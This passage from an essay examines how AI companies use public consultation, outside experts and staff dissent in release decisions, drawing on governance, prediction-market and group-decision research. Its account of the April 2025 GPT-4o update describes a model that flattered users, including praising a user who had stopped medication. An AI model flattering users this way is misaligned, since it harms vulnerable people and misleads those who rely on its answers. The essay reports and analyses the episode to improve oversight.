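Researchers disagree somewhat about how much the comments change. Marissa Golden, in *Interest Groups in the Rule-Making Process* (1998), studied eleven rules and found that agencies seldom altered the core of a proposal. Susan Webb Yackee, in *Sweet-Talking the Fourth Branch* (2006), compared over 1,400 comments with the changes to 40 rules and found that agencies tended to move toward what commenters wanted. There is no good single figure for how often comments matter, because the answer depends on which rules a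 researcher picks and how large a change has to be to count.

The evidence is better on whose comments matter. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee found that businesses sent most of the comments on agency rules and had more influence than other groups. Their influence may come from better technical information, but an agency that hears mainly from businesses will know more about a rule's costs than its benefits. The rules studied were mostly obscure, so the pattern may differ in famous disputes.

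Large numbers of comments don't seem to make up for a lack of technical detail. In *Lost in the Flood?*, Steven Balla and colleagues studied mass comment campaigns aimed at the Environmental Protection Agency and found that the agency was less likely to change a rule in response to them than to more technical comments. Mass comments are also easy to fake. The Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments on its 2017 plan to repeal net neutrality, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

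An AI company that opened a comment page before each launch would probably get similar results, with detailed submissions from large customers and rivals and many short messages that it could ignore. Consulting a random sample of people, as Meta's forums did, avoids much of this. Above all, AI consultations lack the legal pressure to respond. OpenAI chose to explain why it rejected two popular proposals in 2025.

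### Is it for show?

In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), the classic criticism of public consultation, US policy analyst Sherry Arnstein ranked forms of participation by how much power they give people. She called consultation tokenism when nothing ensures that those in charge will act on what they hear. By her standard, all the company exercises described above are tokenism.

Others doubt the companies' motives. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, reads the company's policy paper as marketing. He notes that OpenAI called for "mechanisms for public input" and outside audits after lobbying against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required such audits. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, is more hopeful and argues that consultation could rebuild public trust in AI and the institutions that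 govern it. But a company that consults the public to win trust may benefit even if it ignores the responses.

The best reply to this criticism is that people can give useful advice without having the power to decide. OpenAI published its participants' responses, so critics can check how it interpreted them, and the company did change some of its rules. It would also be strange to let 1,000 English readers decide for everyone else. Arnstein's ladder measures how much power participants have, and giving them more doesn't always produce better decisions. Still, a company that wants credit for consulting people should be able to name a decision that would have gone differently without them. OpenAI and Anthropic can each point to modest changes to their general rules, but neither can point to a release decision that consultation changed.

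Some proposals would give the public real power. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, wants 100 randomly selected Americans to serve two-year terms after three months of training. They would choose three model constitutions, and companies would have to adopt one of them to win certain federal contracts. This would give the public influence over how models behave, but a model could follow an approved constitution and still be too dangerous to release. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, favours a global citizens' assembly, independent of AI companies and governments, to slow the development of dangerous systems. This assembly would be closer to deciding on releases, but companies or governments would have to agree to obey it.

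### Consulting people about a secret

Companies have a serious practical objection to consulting the public before a release. An unreleased model is a trade secret, and the details of its dangers may help attackers. For example, a company can't tell thousands of people exactly how its model breaks into computers and then ask them whether to release it.

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) suggests having AI agents deliberate on people's behalf. An agent interviews a person about their views and then argues for those views in a discussion with other agents. In principle, the agents could see confidential information that the company can't show to the public.

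Researchers from the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind tested three ways for 746 people to help divide a budget among AI safety priorities. Participants joined the discussion themselves, sent an agent, or gave their views to a single AI system that decided alone. Most preferred to take part themselves. But agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single system and direct participation, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness.

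The method has problems that would matter for a release decision. In nearly 6,000 simulated discussions, agents had more influence if their users told them to write longer messages or cooperate less, so people who know how to instruct an agent would get more of what they want. When agents drafted policies in words instead of dividing a budget, they agreed almost immediately, which is worrying if the people they represent disagree deeply. And if an agent relies on secret evidence, the person it represents can't check whether it argued well. This is a bigger problem when the agent runs on a model made by the company whose launch is under discussion.

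A simpler solution is for a company to ask the public about standards before it has a model to keep secret. People can discuss how reliable an age check must be before a chatbot offers erotica, or what risk of a serious cyberattack is acceptable in return for better software, without seeing an unreleased product. The company could put their answers into a safety framework, and staff could test each model against them. Another simple option is to show confidential material to a small panel under a nondisclosure agreement, as companies already do with expert reviewers.

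Secrecy is also a weaker excuse for not consulting the public once a company has announced a model. The public knew that Astra and Mythos existed and roughly why they were dangerous, so each model's developer could have asked a representative panel about the terms of a wider release without revealing specific software flaws.

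## How does staff feedback differ from outside feedback?

A company that asks staff, outside experts, users and the general public about the same model may get four different answers. This is partly because the groups disagree about what matters, but they also see different evidence at different times and have different things to lose by being honest.

| | Staff | Outside experts | Users | General public |
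|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to information | Failed tests, deadlines, earlier versions | What the company shares | Their own conversations | Published reports and news |
| Timing | From training onwards | Usually shortly before launch, sometimes after | A few in A/B tests, most after launch | Rarely before a particular launch |
| Expertise | How this model behaves | Testing methods, or fields such as biology | Their own needs | Which risks they would accept |
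| Incentives | Salary, shares, career, loyalty to colleagues | Fees, reputation, access to the next model | A product they enjoy | Less risk, perhaps with little to gain from the product |
| Independence of errors | Low, since they share tools and assumptions | Higher if they gather their own evidence | Separate from staff errors, but users share some tastes | Separate from staff errors, but many people read the same news |
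| Freedom to speak | Confidentiality rules and fear for their jobs limit it | Nondisclosure agreements limit it | High | High |

Staff who own shares in the company gain if a launch goes well, and those who want to delay a model may sit next to someone who has spent a year working on it.

These pressures also make a staff objection more believable. An engineer who opposes a launch is arguing against her own financial interest and may annoy her manager, so she probably has a reason. A user who complains online takes no such risk. But the same pressures make silence hard to interpret, because staff with doubts may keep them to themselves.

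When a company counts opinions, it matters whether they are independent. If ten engineers trust the same faulty test, they will all make the same mistake. Outside experts avoid this only if they check what the company tells them. If METR had accepted Anthropic's first answer about the pressure on its model's written reasoning, METR would have repeated the company's error.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

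OpenAI once followed its users' feedback when it conflicted with feedback from its own testers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full account of the decision. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them.

The update combined several changes to GPT-4o that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

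Before launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, and safety tests that mostly covered harm by malicious users. It also ran an A/B test with a small number of users. Experienced model designers talked to the model too, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks".

The automated tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version of GPT-4o. But some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but none of the tests required for deployment measured it.

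OpenAI considered withholding the update because of the testers' impressions, then launched it because users had responded well. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

The fault was serious for some people. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects reports from users, including one who told ChatGPT that they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of the user for speaking their truth.

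OpenAI now calls the launch "the wrong call", though that was harder to see at the time. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, is fairly sympathetic. He estimates that the company had a hundred or more signals to check and that nearly all of them looked strong. AI researchers spend their careers improving measurable scores, so trusting a feeling over the numbers seems risky to them. Willison (2025) is less forgiving in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post with the same title as OpenAI's. He thinks the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule the vibe checks.

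Willison has the better argument, because OpenAI says it uses vibe checks to catch problems its other tests might miss. If the company ignores the testers whenever the other tests look fine, the vibe checks cannot serve that purpose.

### Why the ratings looked good

An A/B test of this kind measures whether users like a new version. This version's responses were aimed too much at pleasing users, so the ratings were unlikely to expose the problem. OpenAI had also used thumbs ratings to train the update, and its A/B tests count thumbs ratings. The test therefore measured something close to what OpenAI had trained the model to do, so a good score was likely even if the training had gone wrong.

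Who rates an answer also matters. Lambert quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the reply. If someone asks whether to quit her job and sell her invention, and the answer calls the invention brilliant, a stranger would be more likely than she would to notice the flattery.

Ratings also capture a reaction to one answer, whereas emotional dependence develops over weeks. In its first statement about the update, quoted by Georgetown Law, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

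Yet users also helped expose the fault within days by posting their conversations online, where other people could judge the answers. A click on a button records only that someone liked an answer. A company that wants to learn about such faults from a trial should therefore read some of the conversations, or have people who didn't take part rate them.

### How much should one uneasy tester count?

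In an invented example, 10% of updates have a serious fault. A tester flags 40% of the faulty updates and 10% of the sound ones, so the tester is four times as likely to flag a faulty update as a sound one. Out of 1,000 updates, the tester flags 40 of the 100 faulty ones and 90 of the 900 sound ones. So 40 of the 130 flagged updates, or about 31%, are faulty.

The A/B test then shows that users like the update. Suppose this happens with 90% of sound updates and 80% of faulty ones. That leaves 32 faulty updates and 81 sound ones, so the chance of a fault is still 28%. The test barely helps because a good result is almost as likely with the fault as without it. If users enjoy the fault, faulty updates might get good results slightly more often than sound ones, say 95% of the time. A good result should then raise the company's estimate of the chance of a fault to 32%.

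Whether a 28% chance of a fault is too high depends on how harmful each error would be. If a wrong release is five times as harmful as a wrong hold, the company should hold when 5 × *p* is greater than 1 − *p*, where *p* is the chance of a fault. This is true when *p* is above one in six, about 17%. Since 28% is above that threshold, one tester's unease would justify a hold despite the A/B result.

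The hold need not last long. Suppose staff can write a test for the suspected fault that passes 90% of sound updates but only 20% of faulty ones. If the flagged update passes, the chance of a fault falls from 31% to 9%, and the company can launch. In April 2025, such a test was hard to write because nobody had said what the fault was. Even so, the testers' unease was a good reason to ask what had bothered them and to spend some time looking for the fault.

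More testers help only if they judge independently. If three independent testers all flag the update, the chance of a fault is 88%. But if all three share a blind spot, such as mistaking any change of tone for a fault, they will wrongly flag the same updates, and the second and third flags will add little to the first. If they always agree, the chance of a fault stays at 31%, the same as with one flag.

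A tester's warning is weaker evidence of a fault when other testers don't raise one. If one of three independent testers raises a flag and the other two don't, the chance of a fault is about 16%, just below the threshold. OpenAI says "some" testers thought the model felt off, but doesn't say how many tried it or what the others thought, so outsiders can't tell how strong the warning was.

OpenAI could replace the invented numbers with real ones by recording every flag and what later happened with each update. This would take a while, because the company had released only five major updates to GPT-4o by then, too few to distinguish testers who spot real problems from those who flag too readily.

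### What OpenAI promised to change

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would:

- treat problems of behaviour, such as deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch;
- block launches on the basis of qualitative signals even when A/B tests look good;
- add sycophancy tests to its deployment process and improve its other tests;
- give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision;
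- announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations.

OpenAI also promised a trial phase for volunteers. In July 2025, Georgetown Law found that outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had kept its promises, because the company had published only general summaries of its fixes and had not arranged an independent check of them. Georgetown Law also asked who had approved the update, which OpenAI left out of its account.

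Some evidence has appeared since. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5, published that August, reports that the new model did much better than GPT-4o on a sycophancy test, though the company built and scored the test itself. The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 also fits the promise to treat behaviour as a reason to block a launch.

The promise to act on qualitative signals alone is harder to check, because GPT-6.1 Astra also had poor test scores. To check it, an outsider would need the testers' notes from several launches, including the ones that went ahead.

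### Employees who bet on their own company

An objection to a launch is partly a forecast that something will go wrong, so its value depends on how well staff forecast. Some of the best evidence comes from company prediction markets, where employees bet on questions such as whether a project will finish on time. A bet pays out if the event happens, so its price is an estimate of the event's probability.

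In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013) studied prediction markets at Google, Ford and Koch Industries, which makes basic materials. Cowgill had helped create Google's markets. At Google, 1,465 people made about 70,000 trades between 2005 and 2007, for prizes worth a total of $10,000 a quarter.

Ford employees forecast weekly car sales more accurately than the company's own expert, with a mean squared error (the average of the squared misses) about 25% lower. Ford's sample was small, and a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in ten. Google employees beat their company's experts by a similar margin, and that result was much less likely to be luck, but the experts had only made their estimates to help set up the bets.

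Google's employees were also too optimistic, especially about whether projects would finish on schedule. Project members and their friends made about 10% of the trades and tended to bet on success. Experienced engineers at headquarters were less optimistic and made more money, and their trades pushed prices back toward the right level. An AI company could similarly ask for feedback from experienced staff who did not build the model, as well as from the team that did.

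The share price affected people's judgement too. When Google's shares rose by 2%, the prediction market's estimates for good outcomes rose by 3 to 4 percentage points and soon fell back. Cowgill and Zitzewitz attribute this to mood, because real news about the projects would have had a lasting effect. Staff at an AI company whose value is climbing may be similarly optimistic when they judge a launch.

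Google's data also show that independent opinions are hard to get inside one company. In *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows*, Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2008) found strong correlations between the trades of people who sat within a few feet of each other. When three employees who sit together raise the same concern, it may be only slightly stronger evidence than when one does.

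Ford's employees did much worse when they had to predict what outsiders would think. They bet on whether focus groups would like possible new car features, such as an in-car vacuum cleaner. The betting odds implied that features with mixed support among the staff had a fair chance of reaching the target with the focus groups, but none of them seem to have reached it. Ford ran these bets for only about two weeks before changing the format, so the staff had little time to learn. Still, the result is a good reason to ask customers directly.

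Managers did not always welcome the forecasts. Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior management closed or restricted a market after it predicted problems with a project. One of those projects became a famous failure, but they could not name it, so readers can't check the story. At Google, by contrast, traders had bet heavily against the company filling a senior post that it had failed to fill for six quarters. An executive joked about "the lack of brown-nosing", and the company changed its plans and filled the post that quarter. Asterisk's *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* calls the overall record of company markets mixed.

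A prediction market would suit some questions about AI releases better than others. Staff could bet on whether the company will withdraw an update within a month of launching it. If the company holds the update instead, it can cancel the bets, so the price still estimates the chance of a withdrawal after launch. A market would work poorly for severe risks, because a bet on a one-in-a-thousand disaster almost never pays out and nobody can learn from the results. Secrecy also limits which questions a company can ask. Google left some projects out of its market because it didn't want every employee to see information about them.

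### Anthropic's surveys of its staff

Anthropic asks its researchers directly what a new model can do, because staff who use the model all day may be able to tell whether it could replace a researcher or is only a useful assistant. Most of the company's automated tests of autonomous work no longer show this difference, because its models now do so well on them.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticizes Anthropic's staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6 on several grounds. Besides the company's follow-up on unwelcome answers, it faults the questionnaire. Staff had to say whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and the lowest answer available was a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was zero.

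The survey's wording could also have influenced the answers. Staff read at the start that the survey was one of the company's main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and the key question appeared under a heading about capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR recommended neutral wording, more respondents and an answer option for a chance below 1%. Anthropic should be able to find more respondents, since it surveyed 132 engineers and researchers for a separate study of how they use Claude.

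Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Mythos Preview, the model it restricted in April 2026. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as had happened with Opus 4.6. This time it left the answers unchanged, which was better practice, but it still discounted them.

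Anthropic concluded that the results were consistent with the model being unable to replace such a researcher. The blogger Zvi objected that the company should have asked whether the results ruled out the model being able to replace one, and he thought they didn't. The survey has the same weakness as OpenAI's A/B test. It can't settle the question because its results would be about as likely either way.

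Another survey asked technical staff how much more productive Mythos Preview made them, and the average answer was about four times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticizes Anthropic for publishing neither the question nor the method. The figure could mean that staff get as much done as they would by working four times as many hours. It could also mean that the tasks they now choose to do would take four times as long without AI, which is much less impressive.

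METR (2026) draws a similar distinction between speed and value in its survey of technical workers. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of days, but the dashboard may hardly matter to the project.

How close the model is to a safety threshold depends on what the figure means. Anthropic's threshold includes AI that doubles the overall pace of progress, which Anthropic estimated would require a productivity gain of about 40-fold, roughly ten times the gain it saw. Redwood's author thinks about fivefold would be enough if the survey is taken at face value, although he guesses the true gain was only about 1.5-fold. A release decision shouldn't depend on a survey this open to interpretation.

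People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. In METR's 2025 experiment, experienced software developers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had slowed them down by 19%. Those tools are now old, and newer ones probably do speed developers up, but the experiment still shows that self-reports can be wrong. METR (2026) thinks carefully chosen questions can still produce useful answers.

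In the first weeks of internal use, some Anthropic staff claimed that Mythos Preview had independently made major research contributions. When the company checked, the contributions were real but smaller than claimed, and some of the apparent discoveries came from the model carrying out a human's plan. Anthropic acknowledges that it checked only claims of success, so it could have missed contributions nobody reported.

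Anthropic relied mainly on the Responsible Scaling Officer's judgement, rather than the surveys, to conclude that Mythos Preview was below the threshold. He formed that judgement by talking to staff and watching their work. Outsiders can't easily check it, so outside tests are a useful complement. In one test, the model had to work out the five key insights behind an unpublished piece of machine-learning research. It found four, compared with two for Opus 4.6, even though time limits held it back. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week for the same work.

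Redwood Research would like a third party to survey staff and managers the same way at every AI company. Ideally, respondents would have thought hard about what the questions mean, even if they aren't a representative sample. An embedded evaluator could run the survey and withhold respondents' names from management, which would also make it harder for a company to question only the people whose answers it didn't like.

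## Does dissent improve group decisions in experiments?

When people discuss the evidence before a launch, each of them usually knows something the others don't. Psychologists have studied such discussions since the 1980s, mostly with students and invented decisions. They have found that groups often overlook evidence that only one member has, and that sincere disagreement makes this less likely. The results are more mixed for critics assigned to argue against a plan.

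### Evidence that only one person has

Many of these experiments use a hidden profile, a task in which each member's share of the facts favours a worse option. Members can identify the best option only by pooling all their facts.

Suppose three colleagues have to decide whether to launch a model, and every reason counts equally. All three know the same four reasons to launch and one reason to hold. Each has also found two more reasons to hold in her own tests, which the others haven't heard about. Each colleague therefore counts four reasons to launch and three to hold, so all three would choose to launch in a quick vote. But together they know seven reasons to hold and four to launch. The numbers come from *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985), which uses them for an abstract choice between A and B.

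Discussion may not fix this. If each colleague has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact all three know has a 66% chance of coming up, and a fact only one knows has a 30% chance. On average, the group will hear 2.6 reasons to launch and 2.5 to hold. People also tend to mention facts that support what they already prefer, which tilts the discussion further towards launching.

Stasser and Titus gave 228 students, in groups of four, descriptions of three candidates for student president. The facts favoured one candidate, who had eight good points while each rival had four. When every student read everything, 83% of the groups chose him. In the other groups, each student read all four of his bad points but only two of his good ones. Only 18% of these groups chose him, even though the members had all eight good points between them and the researchers had warned them that their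 information might differ.

Discussion tended to strengthen the students' first impressions. When everyone's facts favoured the same weaker candidate, 61% of students preferred him beforehand and 75% afterwards.

Later studies have repeatedly found the same problem. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012), in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making*, combined 65 studies and found that groups with a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the best option than groups with full information. Groups did better when they mentioned more of the facts that only one member had. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, found that discussing such facts affected the quality of decisions, but discussing what everyone already knew did not.

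### Disagreement before the discussion

Stasser and Titus expected disagreement to help groups choose the best candidate. In some groups, they gave two members facts that favoured one weak candidate and the other two members facts that favoured a different weak candidate. Of these groups, 12% chose the best candidate, compared with 24% of groups in which every member's facts favoured the same weak candidate. The difference could easily be due to chance, but it didn't support their prediction.

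Giving people different facts didn't reliably make them disagree. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) therefore asked students for their choice first and then formed groups of three. The groups had to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, and each of the others had four good and six bad.

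| Members' opinions before the discussion | Groups | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| They disagreed, and all were wrong | 46 | 26% |
| They disagreed, and one was right | 42 | 62% |
| All had read the full information | 19 | 100% |

The 26% is barely above the 25% expected from choosing at random. Disagreement among people who were all wrong seems to have helped them avoid a shared mistake without leading them to the right answer. The difference between 7% and 26% is 19 percentage points, but with so few groups the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 35 points.

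Having one member who favored the best candidate helped much more. That member had read no more facts than the others, but groups with such a member talked more about the best candidate. These groups are the closest comparison to a dispute over whether to launch or hold, since one side in that dispute must be right. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues could not assign people to these groups entirely at random. Students who saw the best candidate's merits from incomplete facts may also have been better at arguing, which would exaggerate the effect.

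Groups that disagreed also talked longer (about 26 minutes on average, compared with 15) and mentioned more of the available facts (71%, compared with 54%). It made no difference whether one member disagreed with the other two or all three disagreed with each other. Groups with a lone dissenter did worse in an earlier experiment by the same researchers, where only 5% succeeded, but that experiment was less well controlled.

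In *Decision Making in Small Groups*, Klocke (2007) found that training made groups discuss more information but didn't improve their decisions, while disagreement improved the decisions of groups without training. This is probably because people discount new facts that conflict with their first choice, and a colleague who keeps defending the other option makes those facts harder to dismiss.

### Sincere and assigned critics

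A company can't count on someone disagreeing at the right moment, so it may appoint a critic, as Anthropic does with its stress-testing team. The traditional name for this role, devil's advocate, comes from the Catholic Church, which in 1587 began having someone argue against each candidate for sainthood.

Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist at Berkeley, thinks a devil's advocate is a poor substitute for a real opponent. She describes two of her experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, participants discussed by computer, with three other people, how much compensation to award for an injury. The researchers had secretly written the other people's messages in advance. The participants all favoured a low payment. In some discussions, one of the three argued for a high payment, either as her own opinion or because the experimenter had asked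 her to play devil's advocate. Her arguments were identical in both cases.

Participants who faced a sincere opponent afterwards listed thoughts on both sides of the question, while those who faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts defending their original position. Facing a devil's advocate seems to have helped them convince themselves that they had been right.

In the second experiment, reported in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) asked participants to suggest solutions to a management problem after eight rounds of discussion. A sincere dissenter led to more and better solutions than any of three kinds of devil's advocate. This was true even when everyone knew that the devil's advocate believed what she was arguing. Nemeth suggests that people engage differently with someone who is playing a part, because they can't persuade that person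 to change position.

This is discouraging for companies that appoint critics, whose colleagues might discount a critic's honest opinion because giving it is her job. But both experiments measured what people came up with, not whether a group reached the right decision, and a group with a longer list of solutions can still choose badly. Nemeth's article also omits the size of the differences and the number of participants.

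*Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) compared real disagreement with devil's advocacy among 201 employees and managers. Groups often look mainly for information that supports the option they already favour, and real disagreement reduced this tendency more than devil's advocacy did. The result is useful because the participants were working adults, but it concerns how groups search for information and doesn't show that they made better decisions.

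Other research is more favourable to assigned critics. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) report that Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of experiments on devil's advocacy found that people who heard from a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who didn't. Valacich and Schwenk (1995), in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects on face-to-face and computer-mediated group decision making*, likewise report that past research favoured devil's advocacy over relying only on an expert's advice. It also favoured dialectical inquiry, in which the critic attacks the original plan and proposes an alternative.

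*Uncovering hidden profiles*, an experiment with a hidden-profile task, found that groups using devil's advocacy made better decisions than groups that discussed the problem freely. The devil's advocacy groups also had more personal friction, which could make the decision harder to carry out. The benefit may shrink when each member's own facts favour the wrong option more strongly, which is when a group most needs help.

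These findings conflict less than they appear to, because the studies make different comparisons. Nemeth shows that assigned critics are worse than sincere ones, while Schwenk's results suggest that they are better than none. The studies also measure different things. In a hidden-profile task, a devil's advocate can draw out facts that someone would otherwise have kept to herself, and those facts are just as useful if the critic is insincere. Nemeth's scripted discussions gave the critic no such opportunity. The main direct conflict is her finding that a devil's advocate can make people defend their first opinion more strongly. Companies should take that risk seriously, especially if the critic only repeats objections that everyone has heard.

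The results on role-played dissent probably apply more when an executive asks someone to argue the other side in the last ten minutes of a meeting than when a critic runs her own tests, because that critic brings new evidence to the discussion.

In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) gave the dissenting role to a chatbot. Groups received a recommendation from one AI model and then heard the chatbot's objections. The results suggest that groups were better at judging when to trust the recommendation if the chatbot argued against it. The chatbot usually did not make the task seem much harder. Colleagues don't need to worry about offending a chatbot, but it can't report a worrying test result that nobody has given it. If a company used a chatbot it had built itself in a release decision, the chatbot might also share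 the faults of the model under discussion.

### Imagining that the launch has failed

A group can also criticise its own plan without appointing a critic. In a premortem, a method that the psychologist Gary Klein popularised, members imagine that the plan has already failed badly. Each person writes down reasons for the failure before the group discusses them. This gives someone with private doubts a reason to mention them without openly opposing the plan.

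*Back to the Future* (Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, 1989) found that people gave more reasons for an outcome when they treated it as certain. It mattered little whether they placed the event in the past or the future. If that result holds for launches, the useful instruction is to assume that the failure definitely happens. The study did not check whether the reasons were correct, so Klein's 2007 article *Performing a Project Premortem* overstates the evidence when it cites this research as showing that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for it.

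Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) tested the premortem in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence*. They asked 178 people to assess a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic. A premortem lowered confidence in the plan more than other methods, such as listing its advantages and disadvantages. This is helpful if people start out overconfident, as Google's employees were about their projects. But lowering confidence in a good plan is a mistake, and the experiment doesn't show that premortems help people distinguish good plans from bad ones.

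Nemeth recommends a more demanding exercise in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*. Someone spends several days writing pages about why a decision is wrong, then answers questions about them. She thinks this comes close to sincere dissent because it forces the writer to take the disadvantages seriously. Her view is plausible, but it is an expert's opinion, not a test result. The exercise resembles writing a critical review of a safety assessment much more than the experiments on devil's advocacy do.

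### How far the results apply to release decisions

The students in these experiments had little to lose by disagreeing, whereas staff at an AI company have careers and shares at stake. In the pilot study, each student received €9 whatever the group decided, and members of groups that chose correctly could also win a music voucher.

People are less willing to share what they know when their interests conflict. In *Hidden Profiles and Concealed Information*, Toma and Butera compared groups whose members cooperated with groups whose members competed. Those who competed held back more of the facts that only they knew, were more reluctant to abandon their first preference and made worse decisions. Two teams at an AI company may both want a safe launch but compete for credit, staff or computing power, so an experiment with cooperative students probably underestimates how much evidence they leave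 unmentioned.

In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale asked groups to identify the suspect in a crime. Groups containing people who knew each other did better than groups of strangers when members held different clues, but strangers did better when everyone had the same clues. Familiarity may therefore help staff pool evidence, although it doesn't remove the pressure to keep a launch on schedule.

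Studies of real teams are less encouraging about disagreement. *The paradox of team conflict revisited* (Yuan, Yin and Sun, 2025) combined research on conflict and performance. According to *The Myth of Productive Conflict*, a summary from Yuan's business school, UIC Business, all types of conflict were associated with worse results, including disagreement about the work itself. *The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes* (Samba, van Knippenberg and Miller, 2018) drew on 78 papers to study disagreement about strategy among senior managers. It found that this disagreement damaged relationships and disrupted the way managers shared and combined information. Rice Business reports that, among those papers, every one that made a prediction had predicted that dissent would help.

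The experiments are still useful evidence despite these studies. Failing teams probably argue more, so some of the conflict may be a result of poor performance. Much of this research also concerns continuing disputes, whereas the experiments start with a difference of opinion between people who have no history of arguing. But a company that encourages objections should expect some of the friction that devil's advocacy produced in the laboratory. Whether the objections are worth it depends partly on whether colleagues can disagree about a launch and still work together afterward.

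The pilot experiment also required a unanimous decision, so a student who disagreed could keep the discussion going until the others persuaded her or changed their minds. Staff who comment on Anthropic's Risk Reports don't have that power. The jump from 7% to 62% is therefore poor evidence of what a written comment would achieve. It gives somewhat more support to including objectors in the discussion and giving them a say in the outcome.

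In these experiments, the researchers also chose good and bad facts of roughly similar importance and left out extremely bad ones, because a terrible candidate would have seemed unrealistic. In a release decision, one test result can outweigh everything else, such as a finding that the model helps a novice make a dangerous virus. A group would probably recognize the importance of such a result once someone raised it, so for severe risks the main danger may be that the person who knows doesn't speak, or that nobody has run the test. Staff can also bring documents to the meeting, while the students had to rely on memory.

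A more basic limitation is that groups in the hidden-profile experiments start with misleading facts. The best candidate always looks worse than he is, so anything that makes the group doubt its first preference is likely to help. The experiments are therefore informative about preventing wrong releases, but they provide very little evidence about wrong holds, in which a mistaken objector talks a group out of a sound launch.

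Whether dissent reduces harm overall depends on how often the group's first preference is wrong and how harmful each kind of error is. Suppose a group initially prefers to launch, and a dissenter raises the chance of a correct decision from 7% to 62% when that preference is wrong, while a mistaken dissenter lowers it from 100% to 90% when the preference is right. If both errors are equally harmful, dissent reduces total harm only when the first preference is wrong more than about 15% of the time. If a wrong release is five times as harmful as a wrong hold, that threshold falls to about 3.5%.

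The 90% figure is invented. Researchers could measure the real figure by giving some groups facts that point to the right answer, adding one member who sincerely believes the wrong answer, and counting how often the group chooses that member's answer.

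## Do dissent and consultation procedures work in other high-risk fields?

Some organisations have let staff file formal objections for decades, and researchers have compared a few of their records with what happened afterwards. They can't experiment by planting a mistaken dissenter in a real drug approval, as a psychologist could with a group of students.

### Two million reports from US companies

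In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports from employees of more than 1,000 listed US companies, on matters such as theft, harassment and financial manipulation. The data came from NAVEX, whose platform Anthropic has used for anonymous reports.

The two professors measured how actively each company used its system. They counted use as more active if more employees made reports, the reports contained more information, and managers followed up more often, according to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*. They then looked at the lawsuits the companies faced.

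NAVEX's *Whistleblowers Are a Sign of Healthy Companies* reports that a one-standard-deviation increase in the use of internal reporting systems was associated with 6.9% fewer lawsuits and 20.4% less paid in settlements over three years. An increase of that size is roughly the difference between an average company and one that uses its system more than five in six others do.

This doesn't prove that the reports prevented lawsuits. The companies that used their hotlines more were also older and more profitable. Researchers can adjust for those differences, but not for good management that they can't measure. A well-run company probably encourages staff to speak up and also treats them better, so it might face fewer lawsuits even if nobody used the hotline. Some companies may also settle complaints privately before they reach court, which saves money but doesn't necessarily prevent harm.

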